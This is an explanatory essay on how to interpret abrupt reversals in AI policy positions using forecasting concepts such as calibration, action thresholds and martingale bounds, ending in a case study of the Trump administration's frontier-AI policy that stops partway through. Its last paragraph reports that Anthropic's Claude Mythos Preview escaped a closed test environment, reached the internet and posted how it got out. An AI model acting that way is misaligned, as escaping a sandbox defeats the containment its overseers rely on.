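# What abrupt reversals in AI policy positions reveal about how actors were forecasting

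## Why a change of position can have several causes

In May 2023 Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, told US senators that his first reform would be a new agency to license the most capable AI systems (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 118-037*). At another hearing two years later, a senator asked him about a European-style system of prior government approval, and he answered, "I think that would be disastrous" (Lima-Strong, *Transcript*, 2025).

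A reversal is a change from one public position to a roughly opposite one within a short time. Governments, AI companies and researchers have all reversed their positions on AI risk and regulation, some more than once. Some reversals are admissions that the earlier forecast was wrong. Others happen because people have learned something that nobody could have known before, or because a different position now suits them better, and from outside these causes look much the same.

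### Belief, statement and position

A belief is the probability that an actor privately assigns to an event. It can change by any amount, from 10% to 11% or from 10% to 70%, without anyone else noticing. A statement is what the actor tells other people about the event. A position is what the actor publicly supports, opposes or does. Positions change in jumps because there are usually only a few options, such as backing a bill or fighting it, or releasing a model or holding it.

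An executive might privately see a 10% chance that the company's next model will help somebody carry out a serious cyberattack. The same executive may tell investors that the risk is remote and tell a newspaper that it is a constant worry, while supporting voluntary testing throughout. Outsiders have to infer the executive's belief from the statements and the policy position.

Weather forecasters have long had to think about the gap between what they believe and what they announce. In *What is a good forecast?*, Murphy (1993) distinguished three things: how well a forecast matches the forecaster's judgment, how well it matches the weather, and how much it benefits the people who use it. A forecaster who thinks the chance of rain is 40% but announces 70%, to avoid complaints from people who get wet, has misreported a judgment even if it rains.

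The gap also makes sincerity hard to judge. Fritz, in *Understanding the Dangers of Mind Changes in Political Leadership*, imagines a priest who believes, another who has lost his faith but carries on for the sake of his parishioners, and a third who has lost it and carries on out of complacency. All three may behave the same way in church. Sincerity is even harder to judge in organisations, because the "belief" of a ministry or company is shorthand for the beliefs of the people who decide on its behalf, and they may disagree.

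### Forecasts, updates and scores

A forecast is a claim about the future that includes a probability and is specific enough to check later, such as "There is a 30% chance that Congress will pass an AI licensing law by the end of next year." The claim that "AI could become dangerous" is not a forecast, because no outcome would count against it.

A prior is the probability that someone holds before a given piece of evidence arrives, and an update is the change of belief in response to that evidence. Suppose an official's prior is 10% that a new frontier model (one of the most capable at the time) can plan a serious cyberattack. The model then passes a test that 80% of models with the ability would pass, and 20% of models without it. Out of 1,000 such models, 100 would have the ability and 80 of those would pass, as would 180 of the 900 that lack it. So 80 of the 260 models that pass have the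 ability, and the official should update from 10% to about 31%.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated person calls things 80% likely, about 80% of them occur. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, checked 85 rain forecasts this way. When the stated chance of rain was 80% or more, it rained only half the time. When the stated chance was below 20%, it rained 7% of the time. The forecasts separated wetter occasions from drier ones, but the high probabilities were much too high.

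The Brier score, which takes its name from the same paper, is the squared error of a probability forecast, so lower is better. Someone who says 80% scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0 − 0.8)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Brier's own version added the errors for rain and for no rain, so it ran from 0 to 2 instead of 0 to 1. In his worked example, it rained on 3 occasions out of 10. The real forecasts scored 0.19 on his scale, while a forecast of 30% every time would have scored 0.42. The constant forecast would have been perfectly calibrated over those ten occasions without distinguishing the rainy ones from the dry ones, so calibration is important but is only part of forecasting skill.

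Brier wanted a score that would give forecasters no reason to misstate their beliefs, and squaring the error achieves this. Someone who believes the chance is 70%, and says so, can expect a score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Saying 100% instead raises the expected score to 0.30, and any other departure from 70% also makes it worse. Politicians and chief executives almost never face a test of this kind. Voters, investors and regulators reward them for other things, and much of what they say about risk is too vague to score.

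### The action threshold

Even an honest actor can reverse position without a large change of belief. *Firm Behavior in the Face of Severe Weather* (Howard, Klockow-McClain and colleagues, 2021) uses a rule that goes back to a 1952 paper on weather decisions, under which an actor takes protective action when the probability of the event is greater than the cost of acting divided by the loss that acting would prevent.

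Suppose a safeguard costs 10 and prevents a harm of 100, in the same units. An actor who goes without it faces an expected harm of 100 times the probability of harm. This equals the cost of the safeguard at a probability of 10%, which is the action threshold. The safeguard is worth adopting at 11%, where the expected harm is 11, but not at 9%, where it is 9.

| Belief before | Belief after | Threshold | Position |
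|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 11% | 10% throughout | Reverses |
| 2% | 60% | 10% throughout | Reverses |
| 60% | 12% | 10% throughout | Stays the same |
| 9% | 9% | Falls from 10% to 8% | Reverses |

An actor who goes from 9% to 11% has hardly changed their mind, while one who goes from 2% to 60% has come to see the world very differently. Both switch from opposing the safeguard to supporting it, and a newspaper would report the two changes in the same words. In the third row, the actor's belief falls by 48 points but their position stays the same, so a consistent position can hide a large change in belief. In the last row, the actor reverses without any change in belief, because the safeguard now costs 8 instead of 10.

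The threshold also depends on how well the safeguard works. If it prevents only half the harm, the threshold rises to 10 divided by 50, or 20%. Someone who still thinks AI is as dangerous as before may therefore stop supporting a licensing agency after concluding that it would do little good.

Howard and colleagues asked nearly 500 firms around Dallas and Fort Worth what they would do on receiving tornado warnings with different probabilities. When the probability was 25%, 19% of firms chose a response that would cost them something. The share rose to 51% at a probability of 50%, 64% at 75%, and 84% when the tornado was certain. The answers are hypothetical, and they don't test the rule itself, because Howard and colleagues assumed it to estimate the firms' losses. Still, the firms saw the same forecasts and chose to act at very different probabilities. Likewise, two governments can respond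 differently to the same warning about AI while agreeing on the probability.

Changing position carries a penalty, which makes reversals look more abrupt than the changes in belief behind them. Fritz describes fifteen studies by Kreps, Laurin and Merritt of leaders who abandoned a moral position. In eleven of them, participants judged such leaders significantly more hypocritical, and explanations did little to help. Fritz doubts that real voters are so harsh, because the participants read only a few lines of text and knew nothing of what the leader stood to gain. Even so, a leader who fears that reaction has a reason to wait. If the penalty for switching is 5 in the example above, an opponent of the safeguard will not switch until the probability passes 15%, and a supporter will not switch until it drops below 5%. Between those figures, two people with identical beliefs can hold opposite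 positions because they started on different sides. The probability an opponent assigns can also rise gradually for years before their position changes.

### What can lie behind a reversal

Critics usually attribute a reversal to a poor earlier forecast, and many AI forecasts have been poor. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviewed 38 resolved questions from a 2022 tournament on existential risk. Participants had underestimated AI progress, especially the superforecasters (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests). Some later forecasts were more accurate. In Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* the median forecast for the best score on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, was 40%, and the result was 40.7%. On Cybench, a test of hacking skill, the median was 20 percentage points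 too low. A single miss is weak evidence of poor forecasting, because events with a 10% chance still happen one time in ten. It takes many forecasts to show that the events someone gives a 10% chance actually happen 30% of the time.

New evidence can overturn a position that was reasonable when the actor adopted it. Fritz gives the example of a person who supports capital punishment only because they think it deters crime, and who then learns that it does not. The person has to give up the position even though their values have not changed. In practice, this is hard to distinguish from a poor forecast, because evidence that is new to the actor may have been in a public report for years.

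Strategic repositioning is a change of public position caused by changed incentives, audience or allies rather than a changed belief. *Politics as Rational Deliberation or Theater* (Tushnet, 2016) contrasts a view of politics as reasoned discussion of policies with a view of it as theatre, in which participants take on roles and posture. If the theatrical view is right about some reversal, there may be no forecast behind it to grade. Fritz's example is Kirsten Gillibrand, who had a perfect rating from the National Rifle Association as a member of the House of Representatives. In 2009 she took over a Senate seat with a different electorate, and within roughly a year the association gave her an F. Fritz does not claim to know whether she was sincere. He suggests looking at what a leader gains from a change, how often the leader changes, and how fast. Speed seems the weakest of these clues for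 questions of fact. Moral convictions tend to change slowly, but a single test result can justify changing an estimate of an AI model's abilities within an afternoon.

Values and costs can change too. Fritz describes a meat-eater who gives no moral weight to animals, takes an ethics course, and comes to think that their suffering matters, which increases the loss used to set the threshold. Costs seem to have changed for some AI executives. *Silicon Valley paid to kill AI regulation* (Constantin, 2026) cites a Politico report that executives who had backed President Trump's deregulation agenda now called his ad hoc crackdown worse than anything President Biden had proposed. They could prefer written rules to unpredictable intervention without thinking AI any more dangerous than before. This is hard to distinguish from strategic repositioning, where the motive is the reward for being seen to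 support a policy rather than the policy's own effects, because a company that would profit from a rule considers both.

An organisation can also change position because different people are making the decision. The 2025 hearing took place under a president who, as Lima-Strong notes, had made it a priority to remove "barriers" to AI innovation, including Biden's executive order on AI. A government can reverse its position in this way without any official changing their mind. The same can happen without an election. Suppose the five members of a committee put the probability of harm at 6%, 8%, 9%, 12% and 15%, and each has a threshold of 10% for supporting a safeguard. The safeguard loses by three votes to two. If someone at 12% replaces the member at 8%, it wins by three to two, although the committee's average estimate has risen only from 10% to 10.8%.

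These explanations can combine, and then it may be pointless to ask which was the real one. Suppose new evidence raises an actor's belief from 5% to 8%, and in the same month the cost of the safeguard falls from 10 to 7, which lowers the threshold from 10% to 7%. Neither change alone would have reversed the position, because 8% is below the old threshold and 5% is below the new one. Together they reverse it, because 8% is above the new threshold.

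### Five questions for each case

No single test separates the explanations, but five questions narrow them down. They apply to AI, to the pandemic and to finance alike.

1. What forecast was on record beforehand? If the actor had put a figure and a date on the event, an observer can score it. If the actor had called it "unlikely", that could have meant 2% or 40%, and almost any outcome will fit.

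2. What information arrived, and how likely was it on the earlier view? The official with the 10% prior should have expected the model to pass the test 26% of the time. A pass was therefore a mild surprise, good for a move to 31%. An official who leapt to 90% must have had other information, or other reasons. News that an actor fully expected can't justify much movement at all, since a rational person's present belief already equals the average of the beliefs they expect to hold later (the martingale property).

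3. What else changed at the time? An election, a new competitor, a new chief executive or a cheaper safeguard may each be enough. Timing is suggestive and no more than that. When Joe Biden dropped his support for a ban on federal funding of most abortions in 2019, he said that attacks on Planned Parenthood had left access unequal. He was also seeking the Democratic nomination, and, as Fritz observes, few people believed him. The stated reason and the advantage could both have been real.

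4. Did others with the same information but different interests move too? Woodard (2025), in *The Epistemic Significance of Mind-Changing*, argues that other people's changes of mind can be a sign of evidence one has not seen, or of how good that evidence is. If a company, its rival and an academic critic of both all shift within a few weeks, evidence is the likelier common cause. A shift among firms with the same commercial stake is worth much less, and so is one among people who are copying each other. Those who stay put are harder to read: a rise from 9% to 11% crosses a threshold of 10% and leaves someone with a threshold of 20% exactly where they were.

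5. Had the actor said in advance what would change its position? A company that promises to support licensing once a model can copy itself onto outside computers, and does so when that happens, has reversed its position and kept to its policy. An actor who names the trigger only afterwards can choose whichever one fits.

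## How much a sound forecaster's beliefs should move

The official who moved from 10% to 31% when a frontier model passed its test should also have been prepared to lower the estimate if the model failed. In that example, 740 of the 1,000 models fail, and 20 of those 740 have the ability anyway, so after a failure the official should have lowered the estimate to about 2.7%. Before the test, there was a 26% chance of moving up to 31% and a 74% chance of moving down to 2.7%. The average of those two estimates, weighted by their chances, is the original 10%.

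This isn't luck. The test only sorts the models that have the ability into those that pass and those that fail, and it doesn't change how many there are. If A means that the model has the ability, then

P(A) = P(pass) × P(A if it passes) + P(fail) × P(A if it fails)

The left side is the official's belief today, and the right side is the average of the beliefs the official might hold tomorrow. The same equation holds for any piece of evidence, and so for any sequence of pieces. Mathematicians call such a quantity a martingale. The usual example is a gambler's money in a series of fair bets, which may rise or fall but on average stays the same.

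An official who said 10% before the test, but expected their estimate to average 15% after it, would already have a reason to say 15%. The martingale property tests whether a person's beliefs at different times are consistent. It can't show whether 10% was a good estimate, since someone with an absurd prior can also satisfy it.

### The largest jump that a belief allows

The martingale property limits how likely a person can think it is that they will ever become much more worried. Suppose someone puts the probability of an AI catastrophe at p, and r is the chance that they will one day put it at q or higher. Imagine that they write down their belief on the day it first reaches q, or, if it never does, that they write down their final belief. In the first case the number is at least q, and in the second it can't be below zero, so the average of what they might write is at least r × q. That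 average must also equal p. So r × q can't be more than p, and

r ≤ p / q

A sound forecaster's belief has at most a one in two chance of ever doubling, and at most a one in ten chance of ever rising tenfold. If someone moves from 2% to 40%, their starting belief therefore implied at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 40%. For the same reason, a gambler who starts with £2 and makes only fair bets has at most a 5% chance of ever holding £40.

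The real chance is usually below 5%, because that bound assumes that the person's estimate falls to zero whenever it fails to reach 40%. If reassuring evidence would lower the estimate only from 2% to 1%, the chance of reaching 40% is (2 − 1) / (40 − 1), or about 2.6%.

Confident pessimists face the same limit, because a 98% belief in catastrophe is a 2% belief that things will turn out well. Someone at 98% can assign at most a 5% chance to ever falling to 60%. The two limits together make repeated reversals suspicious. The chance of rising from 20% to 60% is at most 1 in 3, and the chance of then falling back to 20% is at most 1 in 2, so the chance of a full round trip is at most 1 in 6. The chance of three round trips in a row is at most 1 in 216. An observer should choose the two levels before looking at the record, though, because almost any long record contains some pattern that looks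 unlikely in hindsight.

A single jump from 2% to 40%, like a single missed forecast, is weak evidence of poor forecasting, especially when critics look for people who have made one. Suppose a forecaster gives 2% to each of ten unrelated events. Even if the forecaster is perfectly rational, the chance that at least one of those forecasts ever reaches 40% can be as high as 40%. The chance that three or more do is at most about 1%, so a forecaster with three or more such jumps in ten has probably been stating probabilities that were too low or overreacting to news.

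The events have to be unrelated. If a hundred commentators all say 2%, and all jump to 40% in the week when a company releases a startling new model, an observer has seen one surprise rather than a hundred one-in-twenty events, because the commentators read the same news. They may all have been reasonable before and after it, and the observer would need their records on other questions to show otherwise.

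People who watch others change their minds can make a similar mistake. A reader's comment under the essay *Somewhat against "just update all the way"* describes someone who hears one person after another announce a new belief, without hearing their evidence. Each announcement justifies a small update, but if all of these people are responding to the same discovery, the listener may count it many times and become overconfident. Anyone who treats other people's changes of mind as evidence, as Woodard suggests, therefore needs a rough idea of how many separate discoveries prompted them.

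When a jump is too large for the earlier number, either number may be wrong, and the bound can't show which. Many people who say 2% have never worked out what they would think in different futures, and mean only that the event seems unlikely. If such a person looks harder and arrives at 40%, they should say the first number was wrong rather than settle on 10% for the sake of consistency. An observer can credit them for admitting the mistake and still conclude that the earlier forecast was poor.

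### Movement and uncertainty

Some people never make one enormous jump but keep changing their minds by middling amounts. Augenblick and Rabin (2019), in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, worked out how much of this a rational person should do. They measured belief movement by squaring each change in a probability and adding up the squares. If the probabilities in order are π₀, π₁, π₂ and so on, then

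movement = (π₁ − π₀)² + (π₂ − π₁)² + …

Augenblick and Rabin measured uncertainty at any moment as π × (1 − π), where π is the probability a person assigns to an event. This is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 10% or 90%, and zero when the person is sure. They showed that the expected movement in a rational person's beliefs over any period equals the expected fall in their uncertainty over the same period, so changes of mind should, on average, make the person more certain.

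One example is someone who watches two tosses of a fair coin and wants to know whether both will be heads. The probability starts at 25% because only one of the four equally likely outcomes is two heads.

| Tosses | Belief in two heads | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| Heads, heads | 25% → 50% → 100% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Heads, tails | 25% → 50% → 0% | 1/16 + 4/16 = 5/16 |
| Tails, heads | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 + 0 = 1/16 |
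| Tails, tails | 25% → 0% → 0% | 1/16 + 0 = 1/16 |

The average movement is 12/16 divided by 4, or 3/16. Uncertainty falls by the same amount, from 1/4 × 3/4 at the start to zero at the end. The two figures differ on any single path. Someone who sees heads and then tails, for example, moves by more than 3/16 without having done anything wrong.

The proof takes one line of algebra. When a belief moves from π to π′, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty equals (2π − 1) × (π − π′). The person already knows π, and the martingale property makes π′ equal to π on average, so the expression averages zero. It is positive when a belief above 50% falls or a belief below 50% rises. People with excess movement therefore keep drifting back towards 50%, as if they had forgotten part of what made them confident.

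Because the changes are squared, large ones add far more to the total than small ones. One move of 40 points adds 0.16, while forty moves of one point add only 0.004. Someone who puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% has an uncertainty of 0.09, enough for 900 moves of one point. *You should update by +-1% on AI doom surprisingly frequently* similarly argues that a rational person might well change their estimate by a point in most weeks. In practice, according to the same essay, people update in larger chunks, partly because they only occasionally think of a new number.

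Augenblick and Rabin then looked for excess movement in 593,218 forecasts by 3,408 people about 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. The forecasters' beliefs moved about 20% more than their uncertainty fell. Careless reporting could explain this only if the forecasts of people who believed 50% had errors with a standard deviation of 13 points, which seems far too large. People whose beliefs moved too much in the first half of a year also tended to move too much in the second half, with a correlation of 0.71 among people who made more forecasts than average. When calculating the statistical error, Augenblick and Rabin allowed for people forecasting the same event sharing information, as the hundred commentators do.

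A 20% excess does not require much irrationality. In one of Augenblick and Rabin's simulations, people who gave their earlier beliefs 95% of the proper weight, on a log-odds scale, changed their beliefs 14% too much, and those who gave them 85% changed their beliefs 66% too much. The tournament's organisers also paid forecasters for taking part rather than for accuracy. On the betting exchange Betfair, where people had money at stake, Augenblick and Rabin found an excess of only about 5% across 286,257 sporting events, after removing rapid price changes that looked like trading noise.

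A forecaster can be well calibrated and still change their beliefs too much. Augenblick and Rabin describe a person who forgets everything except the latest signal. If 75% of signals are correct, this person always gives a probability of 75% or 25%, and is perfectly calibrated because events happen as often as they predict. Yet they keep switching between the two estimates without learning anything. A minister who reports whatever the latest briefing implied could have the same problem, and checking their calibration would not reveal it.

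The movement test can also miss errors. A person who overlooks a piece of evidence passes it, because their beliefs move as a rational person's would without that evidence. The test is also weak when applied to a single record. For someone who starts at 50%, Augenblick and Rabin could prove only that a rational person's movement will exceed about 2.07 less than 5% of the time, and it takes thirteen swings of 40 points to exceed that. They believe the true cutoff is nearer 1.31, which would still take nine. No amount of movement on a single question is too small to be rational. Governments and companies almost never publish a series of probabilities, so nobody can calculate their movement, but repeated returns to an undecided position, with nothing learned in between, would be the equivalent of moving too much.

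### Why an expected date can swing so far

Many forecasts about AI give a date instead of a probability. Augenblick and Rabin show that the limits on movement then disappear, unless something is known about how uncertain the forecaster is. For any series of expected values, a rational person would, in some situation, be almost certain to report exactly that series. For example, an expected value can move back and forth between 0.01 and 0.99 a hundred times if, at each step, there was also a tiny chance that it would go to ten billion or minus ten billion instead.

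Expected dates for advanced AI can move in a similar way, though less sharply. Suppose a researcher thinks there is a 90% chance that advanced AI will arrive in 5 years, and a 10% chance that present methods are a dead end and it will arrive in 205. The expected wait is 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 205 = 25 years. If a disappointing model then raises the chance of a dead end to 20%, the expected wait becomes 45 years. If an impressive one later cuts that chance to 5%, the wait falls to 15. A newspaper could report that the researcher had added 20 years to the forecast and then taken off 30, when the researcher's estimated chance of a dead end had gone from 10% to 20% to 5%.

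Using the variance makes the comparison possible again, because the expected movement of an expected value equals the expected fall in its variance. The researcher's initial variance was 0.1 × 0.9 × 200², or 3,600, which is a standard deviation of 60 years. The squares of the two changes add up to 20² + 30² = 1,300, well below the 3,600 that someone so uncertain should expect by the time the question is settled. If the same researcher had claimed to know the date to within five years, the variance would have been about 25, and the same changes would have been very hard to defend.

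Medians are even less informative, because the martingale property doesn't apply to them. If the researcher's probability for the short wait had fallen from 51% to 49%, the median would have jumped from 5 years to 205. A series of probabilities for one fixed date, such as the chance of advanced AI by 2035, is much easier to judge than a series of medians or expected dates.

### How accurate forecasters update

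These rules set how far beliefs may move on average, but they don't establish whether the people who follow them most closely are the best forecasters. *Small steps to accuracy* (Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues, 2020) studied updating in the same series of forecasting tournaments that supplied Augenblick and Rabin's data. It followed 515 forecasters over 481 questions, which typically stayed open for about three months. The average forecaster made one initial forecast and one update per question, and the average update was 20 percentage points. Superforecasters made about five forecasts per question and moved by 11 points at a time.

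Atanasov and colleagues divided the 515 forecasters into four groups by how often and how far they updated, then scored the groups on a separate set of questions. Forecasters who made small, frequent updates were about half a standard deviation more accurate than average, and those who made large, infrequent ones were about half a standard deviation less accurate. On Brier's original scale, where always forecasting 50% scores 0.5, the small updaters scored 0.29 and the large updaters 0.43. The small updaters also had almost no excess movement, while the large updaters had the most.

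Forecasters who made small updates were much more accurate than others in their first forecasts, before they had updated at all. They moved less because they had less to correct, so we can't conclude from their accuracy that people should make smaller updates. How often forecasters updated was unrelated to the accuracy of their first forecasts, but it was the best predictor of the accuracy of their last ones, as one would expect if frequent updaters were taking in new information.

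Atanasov and colleagues also recalculated the forecasts as if everyone had updated by less or by more. Shrinking the updates by up to 30% made the final forecasts up to 4% worse. Enlarging the updates by 20% to 30% improved the forecasts by only 0.3%. Small updates are a sign of skill, but telling forecasters to be more cautious about changing their minds would probably have made their forecasts worse.

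There are other reasons not to apply these figures directly to governments or AI companies. The superforecasters in the comparison worked in teams, and most of the questions concerned slow-moving political events. Atanasov and colleagues warn that the pattern may not hold where large shifts are common, as in drug trials, whose data come out in a few highly informative steps. The release of a new frontier model may be more like a drug trial than like most of those political events.

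The two sets of results seem to conflict, because the forecasters moved too much for the uncertainty they resolved, yet their final forecasts would have been slightly better with larger updates. One possible explanation is that people react too strongly to some news and too weakly to other news. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, tested this by telling 500 people that a computer had chosen one of two decks of cards at random. One deck had more diamonds than spades, and the other had the same proportions reversed. The participants saw one card and estimated the probability that it came from each deck.

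If 60% of the cards in one deck are diamonds, and 40% in the other, then drawing a diamond should move someone from 50% to 60% confident that it came from the first deck. Augenblick and colleagues varied the proportions from almost even to very lopsided. People moved too far when the card should have taken them to less than about 64%, and not far enough when it should have taken them higher. They treated the weakest signals as twice as strong as they were. On the curve that best fits the answers, a card that should have taken someone from 50% to 90% took them only to about 83%.

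Earlier experiments had mostly found underreaction, but they had rarely used weak signals. Markets show the same mixture of overreaction and underreaction. Augenblick and colleagues found that prices of options on the S&P 500 share index moved too much when the outcome was months away and each day's news revealed little about it. In the last two weeks, when the news was far more informative, prices moved by about the right amount or too little. By the time they published the paper in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in 2025, they had found the pattern in four settings, including sports betting and a more naturalistic experiment. In *Over- and Underreaction to Information*, Ba, Bohren and Imas (2024) propose a related model in which people overreact when the environment is complex and the signals are noisy.

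A viral chatbot demonstration is usually a weak signal about what AI will do to the world in ten years, while a careful test of a dangerous ability can be a strong signal about that ability. If people respond to AI news as they do to cards, they will overreact to the demonstration and underreact to the test. An observer who sees an actor change its mind should therefore ask how informative the news was before deciding that the change was too large. We can't learn from the cards how strong any real piece of AI news is, and experts often disagree about that.

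### Expecting to become more worried

People who debate AI risk have drawn a lesson from the martingale property that if you expect to see advanced AI, and expect to be more worried once you do, you should be more worried now. Suppose someone puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5%. They also think it 80% likely that, within a few years, an AI system will be able to do most of a scientist's job. They say they would probably raise their estimate to 30% if they saw such a system, and would keep it at 5% if it never came. Their estimate today should then be 0.8 × 30% + 0.2 × 5% = 25%.

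This person's 5% also breaks the bound, because the chance of ever going from 5% to 30% can't be more than one in six, and they have just put it at 80%. The mistake is easy to make because an existing system is more vivid than a predicted one. Someone might watch AI improve exactly as fast as they had expected and still become much more alarmed at each release, because they had never worked out what their forecast of the technology implied about the danger.

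The argument works only if the person trusts the later belief. Someone who knows a disaster film will make them gloomy has no reason to raise their estimate of disaster beforehand. People who expect a new AI system to alarm them have to decide whether they would be reacting to evidence or merely to the experience of seeing the system. They should adopt their later estimate now if they would endorse it.

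A rational forecast can be more likely to move in one direction than the other, so somebody who moves from 10% to 9% to 8% should not necessarily have gone straight to 8%. *Rational predictions often update predictably* (Lewis, 2023) explains that today's belief has to equal the average of the possible later beliefs, but those beliefs need not be spread evenly around it. For example, there can be a large chance of a small rise and a small chance of a large fall.

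His example is the French presidential election of 2022. In January, a forecaster might have thought Emmanuel Macron 60% likely to win. The next piece of news was then more likely to be good for Macron than bad. Suppose good news would have raised the forecast to 63%, bad news would have lowered it to 54%, and good news was twice as likely as bad. The average forecast after the news is still 60%, but the forecast goes up two times out of three. The forecaster can't move to 63% in advance, because the good news might not come.

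The skew grows as a belief approaches certainty. A well-calibrated person who is 90% sure of an event, and who eventually learns the outcome, will end up at 100% nine times out of ten, so they should expect their confidence to grow. Likewise, a person who gives an AI catastrophe a 5% chance should usually expect to become less worried as the evidence comes in. Someone who says 5% but privately expects to be much more worried in ten years needs a specific reason.

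A sound forecaster can sometimes predict which way their own beliefs will probably move. Suppose a person thinks there is a 75% chance that advanced AI will arrive by 2040, and a 12% chance of catastrophe if it does, with no danger otherwise. Their overall probability of catastrophe is 9%. If AI keeps improving and its arrival becomes certain, that probability will rise to 12%, and they can be 75% sure in advance that this will happen. They can't predict a rise to 50% in the same way, so if they reach 50%, either something else has surprised them or the 12% was wrong.

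*Somewhat against "just update all the way"* gives another case in which worry can rise steadily without any error. Someone believes that there will be a catastrophe unless researchers first find a way to make AI safe. Each year without a solution leaves less time to find one, so the probability of catastrophe rises slightly. A convincing solution would lower it sharply. Weighted by their probabilities, the likely small rises and the unlikely large fall balance out.

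Lewis therefore keeps the original lesson and rejects only the stronger claim about direction. The average is what a person can and should take into account today. Before calling it irrational that a politician or researcher has grown more worried every year, an observer needs to know how large the steps were and what would have made that person less worried.

### Slow drift and sudden jumps

For a question about whether something will happen by a certain date, a sound forecast falls gradually while nothing happens and jumps if the event occurs. Suppose a forecaster is asked "Will hackers steal a frontier model within the next 12 months?" and sees a 5% chance of a theft in each month that begins without one. The chance of no theft in twelve months is 0.95¹², or 54%, so the forecast starts at 46%. It should fall to 26% after six months without a theft and to 5% with one month left. If a theft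 happens, the forecast should go to 100% the same day.

In the first month, the forecaster has a 95% chance of moving down by about three points and a 5% chance of moving up by 54, so the average forecast is still 46%. Moving down early because the trend is so predictable would give too little weight to the thefts that do happen.

| What happens | The forecast | Movement |
|---|---|---|
| No theft all year | 46%, falling gradually to 0% | 0.02 |
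| Theft in the first month | 46% → 100% | 0.29 |
| Theft in the last month | 46%, falling gradually to 5%, then 100% | 0.92 |

The initial uncertainty is 0.46 × 0.54, or about 0.25, and the movement averages 0.25 over all the ways the year could go. But the most likely outcome is no theft, which produces hardly any movement. The forecaster follows the same rule in both years, but a critic who saw only the quiet year might call the forecaster sluggish, and one who saw only the theft in December might say that the forecaster had been complacent all autumn and then panicked.

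Augenblick and Rabin use a similar example, in which a politician will win an election unless he makes a gaffe before polling day. Observers become slightly more confident of his victory each day he avoids one, and lose all their confidence at once if he makes one. To an outsider, they look much like a crowd that is slow to accept the obvious and then overreacts.

Some forecasters do update too slowly. Lewis suggests checking their calibration over many questions. If events that a forecaster calls 80% likely happen 95% of the time, the forecaster has been too cautious, and if this excess caution grows from the first forecast on a question to the last, slow updating is a likely cause. Economists also test for forecast revisions that keep moving in the same direction. Being ahead of a trend is not much evidence of skill because, as Lewis points out, an overconfident forecaster will often seem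 to have got there first.

Drift can also produce a reversal that the actor saw coming. Suppose an insurer covers the theft of an AI model until the end of the year, and a security upgrade that costs 30 would prevent a loss of 100. The action threshold is 30%. In January, the insurer puts the chance of a theft before the cover ends at 46%, so it wants the upgrade. If nobody has paid for the upgrade by July and there has been no theft, the forecast is 26% and the insurer should now oppose it. In January, the insurer could have given this change of position a 74% chance. If hackers then steal the model in August, the insurer will seem to have changed its mind just before the upgrade was needed, although its forecast was sound throughout.

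## The Trump administration on frontier AI, 2025–2026

Officials under President Donald Trump took office promising that government would not interfere with the AI industry. In May and June 2026, they planned to review frontier models before release, dropped the plan, adopted a weaker version, cut off access to two models from the AI company Anthropic, and then restored access. Most of these steps are recorded in a dated document or a public remark, so an observer can check what officials knew at each point and who had been talking to them.

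### Keeping out of the way

On 20 January 2025, the day he returned to office, Trump revoked President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The order had told companies to test powerful models for safety and share the results with the government before release. *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (White House, 2025) lists it as one of 78 orders and memoranda. The opening paragraphs discuss diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and regulation in general, but don't mention AI. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025) notes that the repeal kept a campaign promise, so Trump had settled on the position before taking office.

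Three days later, Trump signed a second order (Federal Register, 2025), which made it national policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance". He told officials to identify any actions taken under Biden's order that hindered this policy, and to suspend, revise or rescind them.

Vice President JD Vance took the same position at an international summit in Paris on 11 February. According to the transcript in Roll Call's *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris* (2025), he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity", not AI safety. He warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off, and said that AI "will never replace human beings". Near the end he added that this didn't mean all safety concerns "go out the window", but that "focus matters".

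On 3 June 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that the US AI Safety Institute, the government's main team for testing AI models, would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). "Innovators will no longer be limited by these standards," he said in the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025). But he kept the testing, and CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with companies and concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons".

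In October, David Sacks, the White House's AI and crypto "czar", accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fearmongering", as quoted by the law firm Jones Walker. In December, Trump signed *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), an order for which he again gave American dominance as a reason. As late as April 2026, officials were pressing Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*, whose author notes that his fiancé works at Anthropic.

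By then Sacks had left his post, though reports conflict on this. Platformer's column from early May calls him the czar in one paragraph and says in another that he had recently left. He left on 26 March 2026, 12 days before Anthropic announced the model that changed the debate. Bose reported for Reuters that day that Sacks had announced on television the end of his time as a special government employee, a status limited to 130 days of work in any 12 months. An administration official confirmed his departure to Mitchell (2026), in *David Sacks Out as AI and Crypto Czar*. The confusion probably arose because he went on to co-chair the president's council of advisers on science and technology.

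### Mythos and the reversals of May and June

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but chose not to release it to the public because it was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The company instead gave access to a few dozen organisations, including Amazon, Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so that they could find and repair flaws first. Anthropic also disclosed that the model had escaped from a closed test environment, connected to the internet and posted details of how it got out, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Six Reasons Claude Mythos Is an Inflection Point*.

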